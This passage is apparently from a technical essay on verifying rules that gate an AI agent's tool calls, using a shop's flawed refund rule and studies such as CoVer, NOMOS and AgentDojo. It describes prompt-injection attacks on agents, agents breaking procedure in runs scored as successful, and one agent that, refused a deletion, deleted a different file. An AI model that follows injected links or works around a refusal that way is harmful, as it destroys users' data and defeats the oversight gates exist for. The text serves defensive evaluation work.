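Suppose a language model forgets the amount entirely and writes "delivered and at most 30 days old". This rule is non-trivial, but it would pay any sum. To catch it, a tester changes one field at a time. Write x[f ← v] for the record x with field f set to the value v. A rule is sensitive to f if

$$\exists x, v:\ R(x) \neq R(x[f \leftarrow v])$$

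and insensitive to f if no such change ever alters the verdict. Whether insensitivity is a fault depends on the field. A refund rule should be sensitive to the amount, but if the record included the customer's nationality, the shop would want the rule to be insensitive to it.

Wording should not affect a verdict either, but it can if a language model fills in some of the fields from text. For example, the model might read a customer's messages to decide whether an order was delivered, and take "the parcel turned up on Monday" as a yes but "it was on the step when I got home" as unclear.

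The literature uses "invariant" for both of these properties and also for a third, which has little to do with either:

| Property | Formula | Example | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive to a relevant field | ∀x, v: R(x) = R(x[f ← v]) | The verdict stays the same whatever the amount | No |
| Stable under rewording | ∀x: R(x) = R(ρ(x)), where ρ changes only the wording | The verdict stays the same when the customer phrases the request differently | Yes |
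| Program invariant | I(s) holds in every reachable state s | The total refunded on an order never exceeds its limit | Yes, if I is the property wanted |

The first two formulas have the same form, since each requires the verdict to stay the same when the record changes. They differ in whether the change should affect the verdict, which cannot be determined from the formulas. "The lamp arrived cracked" and "the lamp arrived damaged" may be two wordings of one complaint, or the policy may treat them differently, so someone has to decide which is the case before running the test.

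### Requirements that code cannot settle

A rule can read sensible fields and still leave the real decision to a language model. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Anthony Rhodes describes CoVer ("corroborate, then verify"), a procedure that tries to detect this. Rhodes splits each requirement into predicates, the separate conditions it imposes, and sorts them into those that code can settle and those that need a judge, meaning a language model that interprets the requirement in each case.

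Rhodes first tested the obvious way to sort predicates, which is to ask a language model. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) labelled 832 predicates as either "decidable", meaning that a fixed procedure can settle them from stated facts, or needing judgment. The predicates came from the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a deployed credit agent, a synthetic set, and two benchmarks where the right label is obvious.

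The models agreed almost perfectly on the obvious cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA, kappa fell to 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of them as decidable, and Llama classified 145. On the credit agent's rules, the models made the same mistakes. Of the 73 predicates there, 24 need judgment, and the models classified 29% to 71% of those as decidable. These models are old by late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

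More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure with worked examples, they became unanimous on 71 regulatory predicates that they had disagreed about before. Their unanimous answers were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for always answering "decidable".

CoVer therefore uses the models' labels only to choose which predicates to try first. It starts with those that all four models label decidable and goes on to others if the budget allows. For each predicate, a model writes a check c, which consists of named slots and code. A model fills in the slots from the record of the agent's session, and the code compares, counts or looks up the slot values and returns a verdict. CoVer then applies four tests to the check.

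CoVer first tests a check's structure. It rejects a check whose code only returns the value of one slot, because the model that fills in the slot has then made the whole decision. In one check from the study, "not agent_gave_restructuring_advice", a model decides whether the agent gave restructuring advice, and the code only negates the answer.

The second test, groundedness, measures how many of the slots rest on trusted facts:

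$$g = \frac{\text{number of slots readable from trusted fields}}{\text{number of slots}}$$

CoVer requires g to reach a threshold θ_G. Only a threshold of 1 gives real protection, because a single field that the agent can write may decide the verdict. This test excludes the check on customer_consent_logged, a field the agent fills in itself.

For sensitivity, CoVer takes a set D of session records and looks for some slot σ, record x and value v such that changing the slot changes the verdict:

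$$s = \big[\exists \sigma,\ x \in D,\ v:\ c(x) \neq c(x[\sigma \leftarrow v])\big]$$

A rule passes this test if even one slot affects its verdict, so the test is weaker than it may look. The refund rule that omits the amount would pass because its verdict depends on the delivery date. Rhodes presents the test only as a guard against degenerate checks. A shop should run it separately for every field that ought to affect the verdict.

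Finally, CoVer rewords each record with a fixed procedure ρ that adds neutral framing and uses no language model. It measures how often the verdict stays the same:

$$r = \frac{|\{x \in D : c(x) = c(\rho(x))\}|}{|D|}$$

Rhodes calls this "invariance", meaning stability under rewording. CoVer admits the check if g ≥ θ_G, s is true and r is at least a second threshold, θ_I. It sends every other predicate to the judge, including any whose check crashes or needs a field missing from the record.

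### What CoVer's precision measures

Rhodes tried CoVer on the credit agent's 73 predicates, using 36 synthetic session records. Forty-nine of the predicates are decidable, so picking at random would give a precision of about 67.1%. When a check had to survive rewording on only half of the records, precision was 66.7%, no better than random. Requiring it to survive on all of them raised precision to 85.0%, or 17 of the 20 predicates admitted. The tests also rejected five of the seven predicates that all four models had wrongly called decidable.

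This is weak evidence that the tests work, because a standard 95% interval for 17 out of 20 runs from about 64% to 95%, which includes the 67.1% base rate. Rhodes chose the thresholds on half of the predicates and checked them on the other half, where CoVer was right on 9 of the 10 it admitted. Simply trusting unanimous labels was right on 17 of 19 in the same half. CoVer moved 27.4% of all 73 predicates from the judge to code, compared with 56.2% for unanimous labels, and Rhodes concedes that CoVer missed the target he had set.

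The 85.0% is the share of admitted predicates that code can decide (17 of 20), and it does not measure whether the checks are correct. For example, code can decide whether the agent issued a refund within 30 days, so a check for this predicate would count as a success even if it mistakenly tested for 40 days.

One of the credit agent's obligations had three clauses, but the rule generated for it covered only one. Such a rule can read trusted facts, respond to changes in them and survive rewording, yet still miss an agent that breaks the other two clauses. Rhodes accepts that CoVer cannot detect these omissions. Detecting them would require comparing the rule with the text of the obligation, which again takes a judge.

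Rhodes also tried two ways of using a model's own consistency as evidence, and neither worked. One was to fill in each slot five times and treat varying answers as a sign that the predicate needs judgment. On the 20 predicates that reached this test, it was no better than chance at separating those that need judgment from those that don't (AUC 0.42 to 0.48, where 0.5 is chance). The model made the judgment about restructuring advice identically every time. The sample is small, and the output format may have forced the repeated answers to match, but the result still makes sense because a model can make the same mistake five times.

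The other was to admit a check if it agreed with a reference judge on held-out cases. On the AI Act, this admitted 43 of 173 predicates with a precision of 79.1%. For 16 of the 43, however, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a constant check could match it perfectly. All 16 happened to be decidable, which raised the overall precision. Precision on the other 27 was 66.7%, compared with a base rate of 62.2%. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the reference verdict varies.

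### The refund rule passes every screen

R is non-trivial, as the 150-dollar refund showed. It is also sensitive to all four fields, since changing any one of them can change its decision. R allows a member a 750-dollar refund 12 days after delivery, but blocks it if the day changes to 31, if the order was not delivered, or if the customer is not a member. For a non-member, R allows a 150-dollar refund but blocks it if the amount rises to 750. The member's 750-dollar refund, which helps R pass the sensitivity test, is also the counterexample that proved R unsound.

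R passes the remaining screens. It uses no free text, so rewording cannot affect it, and it combines four fields instead of returning one model's answer. Its delivery and membership fields are trusted facts, and the amount is part of the proposed action. Under a strict count, R's groundedness might be only 3/4 because the agent writes the amount, but P uses the same four fields and would get the same score.

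These screens cannot tell R from P because none of them refers to P. Sensitivity requires two records with different verdicts, whereas correctness requires

$$\forall x:\ R(x) = P(x)$$

A sensitivity test cannot distinguish P from its opposite, a rule that allows exactly the refunds P forbids. Any change to a record that flips P's verdict also flips the opposite rule's verdict, so both rules are sensitive to the same fields. They are also equally stable and use the same facts. The rule from the telecom policy that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue had this kind of error, and a sensitivity test would not have caught it.

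| | R | P | The opposite of P | Block every refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict varies | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Every field can change the verdict | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Stable under rewording | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Does more than repeat a model's judgment | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Reads no untrusted claims | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Records with the wrong verdict, judged by P | 15,500 | 0 | 1,464,000 | 21,700 |

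A more careful sensitivity test could catch the error in R. If a tester keeps the customer a member and varies only the amount from 1 to 1,000 dollars, R's verdict never changes. But the tester has to know that the amount should matter for members, which is part of the specification. Flagging every such case automatically would produce many false alarms. For example, it would flag undelivered orders, where the amount shouldn't matter.

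### Rules that are constant on purpose

Screens also reject good rules. AWS's examples of refund policies include an emergency shutdown that forbids all refunds. The shop needs this rule if it discovers that someone is draining its account, but the rule fails both the triviality and sensitivity screens. The rule is wrong on 21,700 records when judged by P, but P is no longer the specification during a shutdown.

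AWS's *Policy create and update* documents a strict mode that rejects a new rule if the analysis finds it overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. The other mode checks only that the rule fits the tool definitions. Strict mode would presumably reject the shutdown rule, so the shop would have to turn off all the deeper checks to install it. It would be better to let the rule's author declare that it is constant on purpose and have the solver prove that it is, because a shutdown with an accidental exception would be dangerous.

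The result also depends on whether the shop screens one rule or the whole set. A rule that always allows order lookups is trivial alone but useful in a gate that blocks by default. Sensible-looking rules can also combine into a trivial set. In another of AWS's examples, one rule allows gold customers refunds below 100 dollars, and another forbids refunds below 500 dollars to gold and platinum customers. Each rule's verdict depends on the amount, but together they block every refund to a gold customer because a ban overrides a permission in Cedar.

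### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

Formal proofs can have the same weakness as trivial rules. Suppose a model checker checks that a system acknowledges every request. If the system never receives a request, the property holds and the checker reports success. Researchers call such a success vacuous. Beer and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 1997 and developed ways to detect it automatically.

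The usual method is to change part of the property and run the proof again. Take the requirement that a lookup of the same order precedes each refund. Replace "a lookup precedes it" with something that is always false, and the requirement becomes "no refund ever happens". If the system satisfies this too, then the original proof did not depend on lookups at all. More generally, a property φ holds vacuously in a system M if it has a part ψ that makes no difference:

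$$M \models \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad \forall \chi:\ M \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \chi]$$

Here M ⊨ φ means that M satisfies φ, and φ[ψ ← χ] is φ with χ in place of ψ.

The pair of rules that deadlocked the shop's agent would produce a vacuous proof. Under those rules no refund can happen, so the lookup requirement holds, along with every other restriction on refunds. Likewise, the rule for customers who are both gold and platinum never allows anything, so a solver can prove it sound against any specification. The shop should ask for both the proof and at least one example of a refund that the system allows.

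Ordinary tests can also pass without testing what they are meant to test. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another task, a check for malicious scripts looked for a pop-up alert in a browser. When the browser failed to start, no alert appeared, and the check passed.

Not every vacuous result is a mistake. During an emergency shutdown, for example, every restriction on refunds holds vacuously, as the shop intends. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not consider every case found in real projects a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check.

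A non-vacuous proof may still establish very little. A solver can prove that R allows some refunds and blocks others. A vendor could then truthfully call R "formally verified", even though R would still pay the member 750 dollars.

Vacuity detection misses another defect, which *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes in tests for an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the oval that a waiting aircraft flies, but calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function for turns. When Canedo introduced a fault that made the oval 24% too narrow, the expected width shrank as well, and the test passed despite a tolerance of only 6%. A vacuity check would find nothing wrong, because the result does depend on both widths. Basing the expected width on published flight procedure instead let the test catch 8 more of 46 deliberately introduced faults. These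 figures come from one author's work on one system, but a shop could easily make the same mistake. If a test of R takes the refund limit for members from R's own settings, and the settings contain no limit, the test will count a payment of 750 dollars as correct.

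## Checking rules against tool definitions and recorded runs

A rule can pass every screen and still be unworkable because it requires something the agent's tools cannot provide. A developer can find many such rules by comparing each rule with the definitions of the tools it governs. The developer can then replay the rule over logs of the agent's past work to see whether it would have blocked calls the agent needed to make. Neither check requires a prover or a written specification. NOMOS uses both on the rules it compiles, and Yu and colleagues counted the defects each check found.

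### How NOMOS represents a rule

A NOMOS rule has five parts:

$$r = (\text{id},\ \text{type},\ \text{tools},\ \text{condition},\ \text{clause})$$

A rule's clause is the policy sentence behind it, and its tools are the ones it guards. Its type is either "forbidden" or "precondition". A forbidden rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. If the gate has no record of whether the customer agreed or objected to a refund, the precondition "the customer has agreed" blocks the refund, but a rule that forbids refunds when "the customer has objected" allows it. The compiler therefore favors preconditions for confirmations and authorizations.

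The language model can only choose conditions from a fixed list, which people write in advance (34 conditions across three customer-service domains). They also fill in two tables. For a condition π, Enable[π] lists the tools that can lift the block, and Reads[π] lists the arguments that the condition checks. The model's output varies from run to run, so NOMOS runs it five times on each policy and keeps the rules that most runs produce.

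### Comparing a rule with its tools

Let S be the set of tools the agent has, W the tools that change something, $P_t$ the argument names that tool t accepts, and T the tools that a candidate rule guards. NOMOS takes each candidate through these steps:

1. Reject the rule if π is not on the list of conditions.
2. Reject it if Enable[π] names tools but the agent has none of them, since nothing could ever lift the block.
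3. Remove from T any tool that does not exist. If the model wrote "all tools", reject the rule unless its condition makes sense for every tool.
4. If π concerns the customer's confirmation, remove from T every tool outside W, so that lookups don't need approval.
5. If π reads arguments, remove from T every tool that accepts none of them.
6. Remove from T every tool in Enable[π], since a rule must not block the tools that would satisfy it.
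7. Reject the rule if T is now empty. Otherwise keep it with the tools that remain.

NOMOS then compares the surviving candidates with each other, looks for rules that require contradictory states for the same tool, and takes the majority vote. Every step operates on small sets of names, so the whole pass takes milliseconds. The gate repeats most of these steps whenever it loads a rule file, including one a person has edited.

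Step 6 caught the most damaging rule. Under the retail policy, the agent must authenticate the user at the start of a conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks all tools until the user is authenticated. The agent can authenticate a user only with its two lookup tools, one for each of these methods, and the rule blocked both, so every retail conversation would have failed. NOMOS removed the two tools from T and left the rule in force for the others.

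### How often the defects occur

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule guards "all tools" without good reason | 11 | 2 |
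| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

NOMOS repaired or rejected all 36. Merging duplicates and taking the vote then left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. The candidates come from five runs over the same policy, so one misreading can appear several times in the table. The percentages therefore describe the model's raw output, not the number of distinct mistakes. The model had combined real tools and conditions in ways that could not work, but no candidate named a tool that doesn't exist.

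Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks for a separate batch of candidates. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could never work. No such rules came out with the checks on, but that is close to guaranteed, because the definition of "could never work" covers the same defects that the checks remove.

A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules for the airline agent read an argument that the tool doesn't have. One of its finished rules required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools, although the agent has no authentication tool. The gate dropped this rule when it loaded the file.

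An argument mismatch can also keep a rule from blocking actions it should block. In the simulated workplace chat of the AgentDojo benchmark, a compiled rule was supposed to block actions aimed at unknown recipients. Its condition read an argument called "recipient", which several of the guarded tools do not have. For those tools the condition was always false, so the rule never blocked anything and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. NOMOS replaced the condition with a broader one that reads any kind of target, and none of the attacks succeeded. The repair also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

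### Violations prevented and work refused

Yu and colleagues ran the agent with and without the gate and judged its calls by a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. Among calls that changed something, violations fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline, and from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582) for retail. This comparison shows the effect of adding a gate with checked rules, but not how much the checks contributed. Measuring that would take a live run with the unchecked rules. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, an omission that checks on existing rules can't detect.

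The gate refused 226 attempted changes, and the airline agent made a third as many changes as it did without the gate. It completed more tasks (47.6%, up from 39.2%), apparently because forbidden changes had been ruining the final result. The gain for a single try at each task is within the margin of error, but the gain in tasks completed two, three or four times in a row is larger than that margin. Retail success went from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could easily be chance.

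The cost was much higher in some parts of AgentDojo, for which Yu and colleagues wrote the policies themselves:

| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks, no gate → gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

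Most of these rules allow an action only if the user named its target. A bank customer usually says whom to pay, but someone in a workplace chat might ask the agent to summarize the article Bob posted. The agent finds that link by reading Bob's message, and it could find an attacker's link the same way, so the rule blocks both. The static checks don't detect that the rule blocks a legitimate request, because the rule works exactly as written.

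They also missed a plain error in the airline rules. The policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights, and NOMOS applied this to the tool that updates flights. That tool also changes the cabin, which the policy permits even for basic economy, so the gate refused legitimate upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same error. When Yu and colleagues compared the two sets on recorded calls, the hand-written rules matched all 228 of the compiled rules' airline refusals, including the incorrect refusals.

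### What the static checks prove

For every rule that survives, the checks prove that its condition is on the list, that the agent has a tool to lift the block if the condition needs one, and that

$$\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S, \qquad T \cap \text{Enable}[\pi] = \emptyset, \qquad \forall t \in T:\ \text{Reads}[\pi] = \emptyset \ \vee\ \text{Reads}[\pi] \cap P_t \neq \emptyset$$

If π concerns confirmation, they also prove T ⊆ W. These are proofs because the sets are finite and the program examines every element, but they depend on people having filled in the two tables correctly. They establish that each rule is free of the listed defects, but not that the rule means what its clause means. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes the same limit for static analysis in general, which can find conflicts and dead rules but cannot decide whether a policy captures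 what the organization intended. The refund rule R would pass all seven steps if its condition were on the list, because it guards a payment tool that exists, changes something and takes an amount.

The checks also say nothing about rules in combination. Yu and colleagues built a file of two rules that each pass and together deadlock, and the gate loaded it without complaint. The two rules that deadlocked the shop's agent earlier show how this happens:

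| Rule | Guards (T) | Blocks until | Tools that can lift the block (Enable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | issue_refund | the customer has confirmed the amount | send_message |
| B | send_message | a refund has gone through | issue_refund |

Step 6 checks whether a rule guards a tool in its own Enable list. Suppose Rule A guards issue_refund and needs send_message, while Rule B guards send_message and needs issue_refund. Both rules pass, even though together they make each tool wait for the other.

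A check of the whole file would cost little more. Start with no usable tools, and repeatedly add each tool whose rules some usable tool can satisfy:

$$U_0 = \emptyset, \qquad U_{n+1} = \{\, t \in S : \text{for every rule guarding } t,\ \text{Enable}[\pi] = \emptyset \ \text{or}\ \text{Enable}[\pi] \cap U_n \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

The set can only grow, so it stops changing after at most as many rounds as there are tools. For rules A and B it stays empty, which reveals the deadlock. With the repaired authentication rule, the two authentication tools enter the set in the first round, and the tools that depend on them can enter in the second. If the shop's agent also had an unguarded lookup tool, that tool would enter the set, but issue_refund never would. The method assumes that every condition starts out unmet, so it can report a deadlock that doesn't exist. It can also miss a deadlock that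 depends on how events unfold, such as when a failed first attempt uses up a confirmation.

### Replaying rules over recorded runs

NOMOS next replays the rules that pass over logs of the agent working without a gate. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, it takes the runs in which the agent completed its task and measures

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{calls to the tool that the rule would have refused}}{\text{all calls to the tool}}$$

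The replay tracks the state a live gate would keep, such as whether an earlier change has used up the customer's confirmation, so it returns the same verdict the live gate would give on the same history. NOMOS flags a pairing if the rate reaches 90%.

This caught the telecom rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule had passed every static check, but on replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, or 95.9%. The compiler had also applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The condition was a sensible restriction on restoring lines, so the right repair was to remove it from payment requests rather than delete the whole rule.

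Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 90% instead of 100% because the telecom rule let two requests through. A 100% threshold might have flagged the rule on a small log and then cleared it once the log grew. But the telecom rule is the only defect that has crossed the 90% threshold, so there is little evidence that 90% is the right choice. The replay did not flag the wrongly refused cabin upgrades, because in successful runs the airline rules refused only 31 of 43 calls (72.1%) to the tool for updating flights.

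Replaying the log to look for wrongful refusals cannot reveal R's error, because R is fully permissive and never refuses a legitimate refund. To find the error, the shop has to replay P over the same log and list the refunds that R allows and P forbids. Yu and colleagues compared the compiled rules with their hand-written rules in this way. The compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 recorded airline calls that the hand-written rules refuse, but only 153 of the 190 such retail calls. The method works only if the log contains the relevant case. If no member ever asked for more than 500 dollars, R and P agree on every recorded refund.

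### Why one refusal proves little

A successful run can contain a forbidden call, because the benchmark compares the final state of the database with the expected one, and a booking looks the same there whether or not the customer confirmed it. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a language model flagged 32 successful airline runs by GPT-5 for breaking procedure, and a closer analysis confirmed the violations in 30 of them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score, although the most common violation was only writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

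When a rule refuses a call in a successful run, either the rule or the agent may be at fault. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review all 109 such refusals from the airline and retail replays. Claude considered 57 of the refused calls permissible. In 48 of those, the dispute was over whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. Transcripts showed that the gate was right to refuse 6 of the other 9 calls and wrong to refuse 3. They also showed that the gate had wrongly refused a fourth call, though Claude had agreed with that refusal. All four wrongly refused calls were cabin upgrades.

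*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up that uses the gate's verdicts to train agents, reports 71 successful AgentDojo runs that contained a refused call. In 26 of them, the gate had refused the action the user requested.

A high refusal rate is better evidence that a rule is wrong than a single refusal is. If a rule refuses nearly every payment request in runs that ended well, either the rule is wrong or the agent broke the policy in the same way almost every time. The agent may still be the one at fault. The airline's confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs, mostly because the agent tends to make a second change after a single "yes". If an agent never asked for confirmation, a correct confirmation rule would refuse all of its bookings. Six calls are also too few to estimate a rate with any confidence, and successful runs contained no calls at all to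 the tool that issues compensation certificates.

Yu recommends a more precise test, replaying the log to confirm that the gate allows every change a task requires. This test found faulty refusals on five tasks and identified the rule responsible for each. The benchmark supplies a list of the required changes, but the shop would have to pay someone to mark them in its logs.

### What happens after a refusal

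A log records what the agent did after a call succeeded. If a rule blocks that call during replay, the later events in the log might not have happened. The airline's confirmation rule looked very harmful in replay, but success went up in live runs because an agent can respond to a refusal by asking the customer and trying again.

An agent can also respond badly to a refusal. In one AgentDojo run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate refused the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1 instead, which the gate allowed because the user's request happened to contain a list numbered from 1. A replay would have counted one refusal but not shown that file 1 was lost.

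The wording of a refusal can also affect what the agent does next. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate with five Qwen models and varied only the message that the agent received after a refusal. Agents went on to properly complete 34 blocked actions when the message reported only that the call had not run, and 48 when it named the violated rule and added a hint. With the second message, task success rose for four of the models and fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of this is noise. The rules were the same in both conditions, so a replay over any given log would have produced the same refusals for both and would not have shown the effect of the wording.

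A good simulator can fill this gap where one exists. *REINS* (2026) describes a driving agent that tests each proposed rule by simulating the road ahead. Over 1,000 highway episodes, a format check rejected 2.1% of the proposals and simulation rejected another 18.0%. The reliability of this test depends on the simulator's accuracy, and customers are harder to simulate than cars. The shop would probably do better to run the gate on a small share of real conversations and have staff follow up every refusal.

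### Discarding a rule after one false refusal

*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter replay test. Its agents work in text-based simulations of household chores, online shopping and crafting. A language model analyzes actions that failed in 50 training tasks per simulation and writes rules, as short Python functions, that predict such failures. The system then runs each rule on every recorded action and discards any rule that blocks even one action that worked. It repeatedly picks the remaining rule that blocks the most failed actions not yet covered, and stops when no rule would block any more of them.

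| Simulation | Actions that worked | Actions that failed | Candidate rules | Rules with no false refusal | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 644 | 159 | 17 | 15 | 6 |
| Online shopping | 190 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Crafting | 497 | 219 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

In the household tasks, removing the rules raised the share of invalid actions from 11.81% to 26.33% and lowered task success from 94.78% to 85.82%. The 11.81% that remains with the rules in place is partly because the test keeps only rules with a perfect record, and the agent can do anything that no rule forbids. The agent's retry limit may also contribute. After five rejected revisions, the agent carries out its last choice anyway, so the rules don't always block the actions they forbid.

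The strict test suits these simulations because their labels have almost no errors. An action counts as failed if the simulation rejects it with a fixed message, such as "Nothing happens." The shop has no such signal, and its payment provider will pay a member 750 dollars without returning an error, so a payment that goes through may still violate the policy.

With noisy labels, the test throws away good rules. Suppose a correct rule refuses n of the recorded calls, and each of those calls has a probability ε of wrongly carrying the label "acceptable". If the errors are independent, the rule survives with probability

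$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, a rule that refuses 50 calls passes the strict test 61% of the time, and one that refuses 200 calls passes only 13%. The test is most likely to discard the rules that cover the most calls, and collecting more data makes this worse. If the shop's log contains one goodwill refund that a manager approved on day 34, the strict test discards the 30-day limit. It would also discard the airline's confirmation rule, which accounted for 61% of the live gate's refusals. NOMOS's 90% threshold tolerates such noise, but it would also pass a rule that refuses 80% of legitimate requests.

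Discarding a rule makes the gate more permissive, which is the wrong way to err when payments are irreversible. Whenever a rule appears to refuse a valid call, the shop could instead review the call and then correct the rule, the label or the policy. *TellOnce* similarly allows a check that fails any of its generated test cases up to three rounds of revision before discarding it.

A clean record can also reflect easy data. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no false refusals in 1,000 simulated trials of a gate for robots. It attributes this to the simulation's clear line between authorized and unauthorized actions, and says some false refusals are likely in real use. Likewise, a household rule's clean record on 644 successful actions gives an upper limit on its likely error rate only if future actions resemble the recorded ones.

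## Estimating a rule's error rate from test cases

Wen and colleagues' surviving household rules refused none of the 644 actions that had worked. This is good evidence that the rules rarely refuse a valid action. Statistical methods can put a number on that error rate, but only under assumptions that agent logs often violate.

### What a clean test run shows

Let p be a rule's error rate, the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a case drawn at random from some population. If a tester draws n cases independently, the rule passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

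$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 644 test cases without an error, the bound is 0.46%. A rule with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 644 tests. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this rule's error rate is below 0.46%, because that probability also depends on how plausible a higher rate was before the test.

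Evaluators of AI systems use the same formula. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to learned control policies and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers at 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers.

The refund rule R is wrong on 1.06% of the possible records, so a test of 300 records drawn uniformly misses the fault about 4% of the time. But customers don't send uniformly random records. Suppose that only 1 real request in 20,000 is a member's claim that R wrongly allows. Then a test of 300 requests drawn from real traffic misses the fault 98.5% of the time, and the shop would need about 59,900 tests without an error to claim an error rate that low.

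Kaur measures evidence by comparing how probable a result is under two hypotheses. A flawless rule is certain to pass 300 tests drawn from traffic, and R has a 98.5% chance of passing them all, so a clean result is very weak evidence that a rule is flawless rather than R. Yet a shop that used R for 10,000 requests a day would make a wrong payment every two days on average.

Uniform sampling is better at finding this fault, and sampling from traffic is better at estimating how often customers run into it. A tester who only wants to find wrong approvals can do much better than either by sampling only from the records R allows, since wrong approvals can occur only there and R is wrong on 41.7% of those records. Six records drawn uniformly from this group miss the fault 3.9% of the time, as often as 300 drawn from all records.

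### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes that someone labels every test case correctly. If a reviewer overlooks half of the wrong payments at random, the shop needs twice as many tests. A reviewer who shares R's mistake and believes that members have no limit is a much worse problem, because that reviewer will pass the 750-dollar refund every time it comes up, and more tests will only add false confidence.

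Cheap computing makes this problem more prominent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very long tests, so the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the judge of each answer can be trusted.

The cases must also be independent. R always gives the same verdict on the same record, so running one record 300 times counts as one test. Wen and colleagues' 644 household actions come from 50 tasks, and actions within a task resemble each other. If the tasks are the independent units, the absence of wrongful refusals shows only that at most about 5.8% of tasks would contain one.

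Published safety tests have similar problems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from several AI developers and finds that one OpenAI figure counts repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can directly replace n in the formula.

A third assumption is that future cases come from the same distribution as the tests. If the shop starts selling furniture, claims above 500 dollars might rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 without any change to R. Replacing the agent's language model can also change the distribution, since a different model may propose different refunds.

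A small mismatch between the behaviour used to extract rules and the behaviour used to evaluate them can reverse a comparison between methods. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules from the logs of agents trained on a simple control task and combined them by trusting the rule with the highest confidence. The agents had picked their actions partly at random during training, but the evaluation always used their most probable action. Trusting the most confident rule did worse than picking a rule at random, but it did better than random picking once Liu extracted the rules from behaviour that matched the evaluation.

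Finally, the bound assumes that nobody chooses the cases to make the rule fail, but a dishonest member who knows about R's missing limit will choose such cases.

An attacker who doesn't know the fault can still keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts a test record with no successes can cover. In their example, a harmful task has four steps, and an agent has failed ten test attempts at each. The developer wants to claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent would complete the whole task with a probability of at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the record supports it for only 10. Someone cheating a shop usually keeps completed steps, because a membership bought for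 the purpose remains valid after a claim is rejected. The calculation also assumes that no step is ever easier in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot show.

### Boundary tests

A tester who has read the policy can find R's fault with two records. Both are for a member whose order arrived 12 days ago, one with a request for 500 dollars and the other for 501. P allows the first request and blocks the second, but R allows both, so R fails the second test.

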